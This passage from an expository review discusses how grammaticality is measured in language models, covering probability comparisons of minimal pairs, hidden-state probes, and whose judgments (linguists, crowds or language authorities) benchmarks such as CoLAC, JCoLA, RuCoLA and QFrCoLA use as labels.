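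In a reply, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al.*, used the same probabilities but went back to single sentences. They looked for the cut-off that best separated the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. Together, the three analyses make it possible to isolate the effect of the method, because all of them use the theorists' labels. These are the results for the two models that appear in all three, davinci2 and davinci3:

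| Method | Agreement with theorists' labels |
|---|---|
| Yes/no question about one sentence | 56–59% |
| Probability of one sentence, best cut-off | 58–60% |
| Probabilities of two matched sentences | near 100%, except for centre embedding |

Switching from questions to probabilities made almost no difference for single sentences. Nearly all of the improvement came from comparing matched pairs.

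Leivada and colleagues regard comparing paired sentences as a lower standard, since people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner. This is a fair objection to calling the pair results human-like, because nobody showed people the pairs. But the cut-off test used raw probabilities, which tend to fall as sentences get longer. One adverb sentence has six words and some of the centre-embedded sentences have more than twenty, so a single cut-off partly sorts sentences by length.

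The answer key matters more for the human scores. On centre embedding, people agreed with the labels only 47.1 percent of the time, as one would expect if many of them prefer the version with a missing verb. People accepted adverb sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work" 43 percent of the time, though the key lists them as ungrammatical. Some also accepted every sentence that used "themselves" for one person. Dentella and colleagues attribute human errors to limited variation between speakers and to lapses from causes such as tiredness. Hu and colleagues argue that the variation is systematic, and the two clusters of raters for "themselves" support this view.

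They also compared the models with people's judgments directly. The more a sentence's probability exceeded its partner's, the more often people accepted the sentence, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 for the two models. The comparison is imperfect because people judged one sentence at a time, while the model measure compared two. The correlations still show that the models' preferences track human acceptance in addition to the labels.

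Finally, Hu and colleagues repeated the yes/no test with the full instructions people had received, which asked for "C" or "N". The two older models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 agreed with the theorists more often than people did. Leivada and colleagues found that one answer counted as correct was "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which looks more like a continuation of the text than a judgment. They don't say how many answers were like this. In any case, agreeing with the theorists more often than people do partly means rejecting sentences that many speakers accept.

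Newer models have weakened the case against asking models directly for ratings. In the 2026 experiments that Lappin describes, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.89. InternVL3-8B's ratings correlated at 0.88 and its probabilities at 0.72. The exception was llava-1.5, whose ratings correlated at only 0.39, although its probabilities correlated well. Its developers had not trained it to follow prompts, so its poor ratings support Hu's point that a direct question also tests other abilities.

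### Why good and bad sentences overlap

Leivada and colleagues' demand for a cut-off assumes that a model which knows the grammar should give every good sentence a higher probability than every bad one. Jennifer Hu and another group of colleagues explain why it shouldn't in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*. They treat writing as two steps. A writer has a message and then puts it into words, usually correctly but occasionally with an error. If $P(m)$ is the probability of the message and $e$ is the small chance of a particular error, then approximately

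$$\log P(\text{good}) = \log P(m), \qquad \log P(\text{bad}) = \log P(m) + \log e$$

Suppose one message is common and another is rare, and writers make the error once in a thousand times:

| Message | Good sentence | Bad sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Rare | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 trillion |

In each row, the good sentence is a thousand times as probable as the bad one. But the bad sentence with the common message is still a hundred times as probable as the good sentence with the rare message. The same thing happens in a real model, GPT-2, which gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

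The theory makes three predictions:

- Across minimal pairs, the probabilities of the good and bad sentences should rise and fall together, since the two sentences share a message.
- Pairs with a larger gap in log probability should also have a larger gap in human ratings.
- Good and bad sentences may overlap heavily in probability once they are no longer in pairs.

The researchers tested these predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3. In both languages, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, and the correlation was weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning.

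Only the prediction about ratings needed human data, which existed for fewer than 1 percent of the pairs: 1,883 English pairs from the two journal studies and 213 Chinese pairs from the textbook study. The researchers set aside the quarter of these pairs whose sentences were least similar. In both languages, the difference in probability between the two sentences in a pair correlated with the difference in their ratings. The correlation was weaker for English pairs with less similar sentences, as the theory predicts, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern.

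To measure overlap, the researchers pooled the English sentences and calculated the AUC, the chance that a random good sentence scores higher than a random bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Like the point-biserial correlation, the AUC needs no cut-off. It never exceeded 0.75 with raw probability, SLOR or three other corrections. Yet the same models were right on about 80 percent of matched pairs.

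The theory is a good answer to the claim that overlapping scores prove a model doesn't know grammar. But people's ratings overlap much less, since a single cut-off matched about 90 percent of the linguists' marks in the 2013 journal sample. People are evidently better than SLOR at discounting an unlikely message, so even corrected probabilities are a poor substitute for ratings of single sentences.

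The correlation with ratings doesn't show that grammar is graded, either. In this theory, every sentence is simply grammatical or ungrammatical, and the gaps vary in size because rarer errors lower a sentence's probability more.

### Signals inside the model

A model's intermediate calculations may contain information about grammar that has little effect on its final probabilities. For each sentence, these calculations produce long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the sentence is grammatical.

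In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe without linguists' labels. They copied 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, then damaged the copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies. It then separated good from bad sentences in BLiMP, CoLA and a third English benchmark better than probability did.

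The probe also worked in languages it was not trained on. For one model, Gemma-2-9B, the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.83 in Swedish and from 0.47 to 0.65 in Russian. Probability remained better at choosing between matched Dutch sentences. It was also better at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones when both were grammatical, which suggests that the probe responds more to form than to meaning.

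Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the hidden states of good sentences and of bad sentences from LI-Adger, and used the difference between the averages to classify BLiMP's sentences. They counted the probe as successful on a set if it beat a probe fitted to shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least five percentage points, which is a modest standard. It succeeded on 13.4 percent of BLiMP's 67 sets for the smallest model and 94.0 percent for Qwen3-14B.

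Li and Kim also checked whether their probe was merely detecting probability. They fitted it to improbable good sentences and probable bad ones, so that a probe relying on probability would give the wrong answers. No model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points. On matched sentences, the probe did up to 13.4 points worse than probability in small models but up to 6.9 points better in large ones.

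Neither study tested its probe on graded ratings. Wang and colleagues used only benchmarks with two labels or matched pairs. Li and Kim fitted their probe to sentences that have human ratings, but used only the good and bad labels. The results show that hidden states contain information about the distinction linguists draw, but they don't show whether that information also predicts how good a sentence sounds.

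Sentences on which the linguists' labels and the crowd ratings disagree, such as "The ball perfectly rolled down the hill", would help show whether language models fit the ratings better. Wang and colleagues' probe would suit this test because it wasn't trained on the linguists' labels.

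## Whose judgment should a benchmark use as its label?

The linguist who published "John perfectly rolled the ball" starred it as unacceptable, but crowd raters rated it acceptable. Benchmark builders have handled such disagreements in four ways. Some copy the linguist's mark, some use the vote of ordinary speakers, some follow an official authority on usage, and a few keep all the ratings instead of choosing.

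### The linguist's mark

Trotta, Guarasci and colleagues (2021), in *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus*, copied 9,722 Italian sentences by hand from 12 linguistics publications. They kept each author's yes/no mark because two labels simplify classification and preserve the expert's own judgment. They then trained a version of BERT on these labels, and it scored much lower on 1,683 other Italian sentences that speakers had rated from 1 to 7 than on the linguists' sentences. Using speakers' judgments instead of linguists' may be one reason, but the rated sentences also covered different constructions, and Trotta and colleagues set the cut-off for acceptability at 3.5, although the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.

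Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki (2023) built *JCoLA*, a corpus of 10,020 Japanese sentences, mostly from linguistics textbooks and handbooks, with the rest from a journal. They removed examples marked "?", "#" or "%", and any whose acceptability reportedly varied between speakers, so the remaining labels should have been clear. However, when crowd workers judged a sample of 200 textbook sentences, their majority vote matched only 79.5 percent of the linguists' labels. A program that accepted every sentence would match about 83 percent of the textbook labels.

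The majority disagreed with 380 of the 1,751 labels on journal sentences, or 22 percent, and Someya and colleagues deleted those sentences. Every remaining journal label therefore matches the judgment of both a linguist and a crowd.

Deleting the disputed sentences makes human scores hard to interpret. Someya and colleagues found that several models did better than individual people on the textbook sentences, but none did on the journal sentences. They take this as a sign that models struggle with more complex constructions. But individual workers' 85.4 percent agreement with the journal labels excludes the deleted sentences. At most half of the workers can have agreed with the label on each of those, so their agreement over all 1,751 sentences was at most 78 percent, and the deletion raised the human score by at least seven points.

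Newer models do better on the journal sentences, which should be the harder ones. Xing and colleagues tested eight models without training them on JCoLA, and all eight had a higher MCC on the journal part. GPT-4o's MCC rose from 0.405 to 0.660 and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.400 to 0.675. The journal part has a smaller share of good sentences, which can raise MCC by itself, but GPT-4o's accuracy also rose, from 81 to 87 percent. Cleaner labels in the journal part are a likely cause of the higher scores.

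### Two labels for each sentence

*Revisiting Acceptability Judgements* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents CoLAC, a Chinese corpus in which every sentence has two labels. Its 7,495 sentences come from a textbook, a handbook and 68 journal articles. The first label is the original author's. For the second, at least five native speakers rated each sentence on a four-point scale, and the researchers converted the average into "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

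The article's first version doesn't give the cut-off. If it was the midpoint, 2.5, a sentence rated 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 would be labelled unacceptable, because its average is 2.4. If one rater had rated it one point higher, it would be labelled acceptable.

Hu and colleagues don't report how often the two labels differ, but their error analysis allows an estimate. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on the crowd labels and tested it on the development sentences. The two labels differed for 37 percent of the sentences it got wrong and 15 percent of those it got right. The best trained model's MCC was 0.590, which corresponds to about 82 percent accuracy when two-thirds of the sentences are good. If XLM-R was about that accurate, 1,000 sentences would divide like this:

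| | Labels agree | Labels differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model matches the crowd | 697 | 123 | 820 |
| Model contradicts the crowd | 113 | 67 | 180 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

The labels then differ for about 19 percent of the sentences. The estimate stays between 18 and 21 percent if the model's accuracy was anywhere from 75 to 85 percent. Juzek found 17 percent for English, and the Japanese figures are 20 to 22 percent, so CoLAC's rate is not unusual. Linguists and other speakers disagree much less about which of two sentences is more acceptable. In Hu and colleagues' study of pairs from articles on Chinese syntax, speakers confirmed 92 percent of the published contrasts, counting retests.

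The choice of label also changes the model's score. When the two labels differ and the model contradicts the crowd, it agrees with the linguist. The model would get 697 + 67 = 764 sentences right if scored against the linguists' labels, or 76 percent instead of 82. This figure is rough, and it applies to a model that learned from the crowd's labels. A model trained on the linguists' labels might instead score lower against the crowd's.

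Hu and colleagues used the crowd label in all their experiments. Against that label, the average rater had an MCC of 0.651, above the best trained model's 0.590 and ChatGPT's 0.483. Two years later, DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.711 on the development sentences without training on CoLAC.

Using crowd labels favors human raters, because the labels come from people like them. If the crowd and the linguists agree on 81 percent of the sentences, even the crowd's averaged label would have an MCC of only about 0.57 against the linguists' labels. A single rater would probably score lower. The same model answers could therefore score below the human raters on one set of labels and above them on the other.

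### A vote with checks

In RuCoLA, a Russian corpus, the source of a sentence determined who labeled it. Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues (2022) took 9,837 sentences from linguistics publications and school exam tasks and kept the original labels. The other 3,608 came from translation and paraphrasing programs and had not been marked by linguists, so crowd workers voted on them.

The workers were certified native speakers who first practised on 30 sentences and got an explanation after each wrong answer. Those who got more than 70 percent right could start the real task, in which one sentence in five was a control with a known answer. Each sentence received three to five votes. About 1,300 workers took part, and the researchers kept the votes of the 960 who got more than half of the controls right. Thirty students of linguistics and philology then checked the sentences that the majority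 had rejected. They classified each error and could overrule the vote.

These checks have gaps. Someone who answers at random gets about half of the controls right, so some careless workers could still pass. The students checked only rejected sentences, so a bad sentence that the workers accepted kept its label. The practice round also taught workers the researchers' idea of acceptability, which treats nonsense such as "Luke stops luck from doing this" as unacceptable. That idea is better suited to filtering out bad machine translations than to testing syntax.

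People's higher MCC on the voted labels is weak evidence that a crowd's labels are better. Their MCC was 0.67 on the voted labels and 0.57 on the published ones, but their accuracy was almost the same, at 84.6 and 83.6 percent. Most of the gap in MCC comes from the share of good sentences, which is 65 percent for the voted labels and 74 percent for the published ones. With a 65 percent share, an accuracy of 83.6 percent would give an MCC of about 0.64.

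### An official authority

*QFrCoLA* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2025) takes its labels from the Office québécois de la langue française, the Quebec government's language office. The office's online usage guide shows correct examples in green and incorrect ones in red. Beauchemin and Khoury extracted 25,153 sentences from the guide's 2,667 articles and labelled them by colour. They made a second test set of 2,675 sentences from the advice of the Académie française in France.

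These labels record the norm the office recommends, not speakers' reactions. For example, the guide rejects "rencontrer les besoins", a literal translation of English "meet the needs", in favor of "répondre aux besoins". Presumably many people in Quebec say it, or the office would have little reason to warn against it. Even if a crowd accepted a sentence containing the phrase, the label would still be correct. CoLA leaves out sentences that break only prescriptive rules like this one.

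A norm also depends on who sets it. Beauchemin and Khoury write that some people may see the guide as politically biased because Quebec created the office to protect its French-speaking culture. They add that the guide's grammar is similar to that of other French-speaking communities. But they also report that Quebec's office accepts both "autrice" and "auteure" for a female author, while the Académie accepts only "auteure". A model that follows one authority perfectly could therefore lose points on a test based on the other.

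### Keeping the disagreement

All three kinds of label give each sentence a single answer. Many researchers now want to keep people's different answers, especially for tasks such as recognizing offensive language. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) found in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* that a majority vote can hide the views of many raters. In one dataset, 82 people marked which emotions a text expressed. For disgust, 27 of them agreed poorly with the majority (kappa below 0.3).

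More ratings don't necessarily resolve such differences. In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found that disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another often persisted when they collected more ratings or changed the amount of context. Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that researchers should treat such "human label variation" as information instead of noise.

To score a model against a distribution, researchers can use **cross-entropy**, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to answers that people often give. If a share $s$ of speakers accept a sentence and the model gives "acceptable" a probability of $p$, the cross-entropy is

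$$H = -\left[\, s \ln p + (1-s)\ln(1-p) \,\right]$$

Lower values are better. Suppose 12 of 20 speakers accept a sentence, so that $s$ is 0.6, and three models judge it:

| Model | Probability of "acceptable" | Matches the majority? | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.95 | yes | 1.23 |
| Hesitant | 0.60 | yes | 0.67 |
| Leaning slightly the other way | 0.45 | no | 0.72 |

Accuracy scores the confident and hesitant models as equally good and the third as wrong. Cross-entropy gives the hesitant model the best possible score and rates the third far better than the confident one, which predicts near-unanimous judgments from a divided crowd.

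Models can't improve their scores by giving every sentence a probability near 0.5. On a sentence that all 20 speakers accept, a probability of 0.60 gives a cross-entropy of 0.51, while 0.95 gives 0.05. A model does well over a whole test only if it gives intermediate probabilities to the sentences that speakers disagree about. Models don't necessarily do this. In CoLAC, disagreement between raters was only weakly related to XLM-R's confidence in the right answer.

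If 12 of 20 speakers accept a sentence, the share of all speakers who would accept it could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent. Ratings of one sentence therefore can't show whether a model that predicts 0.6 is better than one that predicts 0.5, although ratings of hundreds of sentences could.

### The case for two labels

Syntacticians have good reason to object to scoring models this way. A theory that sorts sentences into two classes doesn't predict what share of speakers will accept each one, and factors outside grammar also affect that share.

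Some disagreement also comes from carelessness. Suppose every attentive speaker accepts a sentence, but a tenth of the raters click at random, so that 95 percent of the answers are "yes". A model that gives the sentence a 0.999 probability of being acceptable gets a cross-entropy of 0.35, while one that accounts for the careless clicks and gives 0.95 gets 0.20. Lower cross-entropy is better, so the benchmark rewards the second model for assigning a lower probability to an acceptable sentence.

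People's shared mistakes cause a bigger problem. A model that matched English speakers' ratings would, like many of them, prefer the version with a missing verb of the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog. That would be a success if the aim were to predict how readers react, but a test of grammar shouldn't reward it.

These are good arguments against using the distribution as the answer key for a test of grammar, but not against publishing it. Researchers can use the individual answers to compute a majority label or exclude careless raters, but they can't recover those answers from the majority label alone.

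### Separating slips from real differences

Researchers need to find out why raters' answers differ. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, distinguish simple errors from variation due to the rater, the item or the instructions.

Asking the same people again can expose many of the errors. Suppose again that 12 of 20 speakers accept a sentence. If 12 firmly accept it and eight firmly reject it, nearly all of them will repeat their answers. If instead everyone is unsure and says "yes" 60 percent of the time, each person will give the same answer twice with a probability of only

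$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

Langsford and colleagues repeated whole tasks, but a benchmark's creators could repeat only the sentences that divide the raters.

Repeated ratings may not reveal a misreading, because a rater can take a word in the wrong sense both times, but written reasons can help. A rater who rejects "The car needs washed" because "to be" is missing has understood the sentence and probably speaks a different dialect from those who accept it. A rater who says that cars can't wash things has misread it. Researchers could also ask other raters whether each reason justifies the answer. A reason that others find sensible suggests variation, while one that the rater withdraws suggests an error. Since people may invent reasons, a reason is stronger evidence when the rater also repeats the judgment.

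Reasons take much longer to collect than ratings, but most sentences don't need them. A benchmark's creators could collect ratings for every sentence, then ask for second ratings and reasons only where raters disagree with each other or with the linguist.

### Matching the label to the purpose

If the purpose is to **test a theory**, the linguist's mark is the natural main label, because it records the theory's claim. The benchmark should give the mark as the author printed it, including any question marks, along with the source and the sentence that the example was meant to contrast with. It should also include crowd ratings, so that researchers can score a model separately on the sentences where the crowd and the linguist disagree. Someya and colleagues' deletions make that comparison impossible for their journal sentences.

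Crowds aren't available for every language. Linguists created the items in *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark in 30 languages including Fijian, Kinyarwanda and Dzongkha. The items are also "adversarially selected", which usually means that models tend to get them wrong. Selecting items this way can raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose 5 percent of the original labels are wrong, and a model judges 90 percent of the sentences correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the labeling errors. The model's judgment then differs from the label on 14 percent of the sentences, and the label is wrong in about a third of those cases. A second linguist should judge such items without seeing the first label, and the benchmark should report how often the two agree.

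A benchmark meant to predict readers' reactions should use the distribution of ratings as its label. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing each rater's answers, preferably without names, and explaining how researchers recruited the raters. They also recommend sharing information about raters' backgrounds when researchers can do so responsibly.

For sentence acceptability, the most useful background information is probably which languages and dialects a rater grew up with, and general demographic facts may explain less. Maurer and colleagues compared two datasets on hate speech and offensive language and found that no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself. Most of the clear effects came from the wording of the texts, and a few came from combinations, such as older raters reacting more strongly to hateful words. These datasets don't involve grammar, but the combined effects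 are a reason to publish each rater's answer to each sentence, since separate summaries of raters and sentences would hide them.

A tool that corrects text needs a norm, so an official guide is a better source of labels than a vote. For *DaLA*, Barmina, Norman and colleagues (2025) started from a list of common problems in Danish that experts from two language institutions had written. They chose 14 types of error, such as confusing "ligge" (lie) with "lægge" (lay), and wrote programs that put one error into each of a set of real sentences. Models did worse on these sentences than on those in an older Danish benchmark, whose creator had only removed or swapped words.

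For this purpose, every label should come with the rule behind it, the authority, the region and the date. Knowing how many speakers accept each sentence would also help. A writing tool could then correct the errors that nearly everyone notices and let the user decide about expressions such as "rencontrer les besoins".
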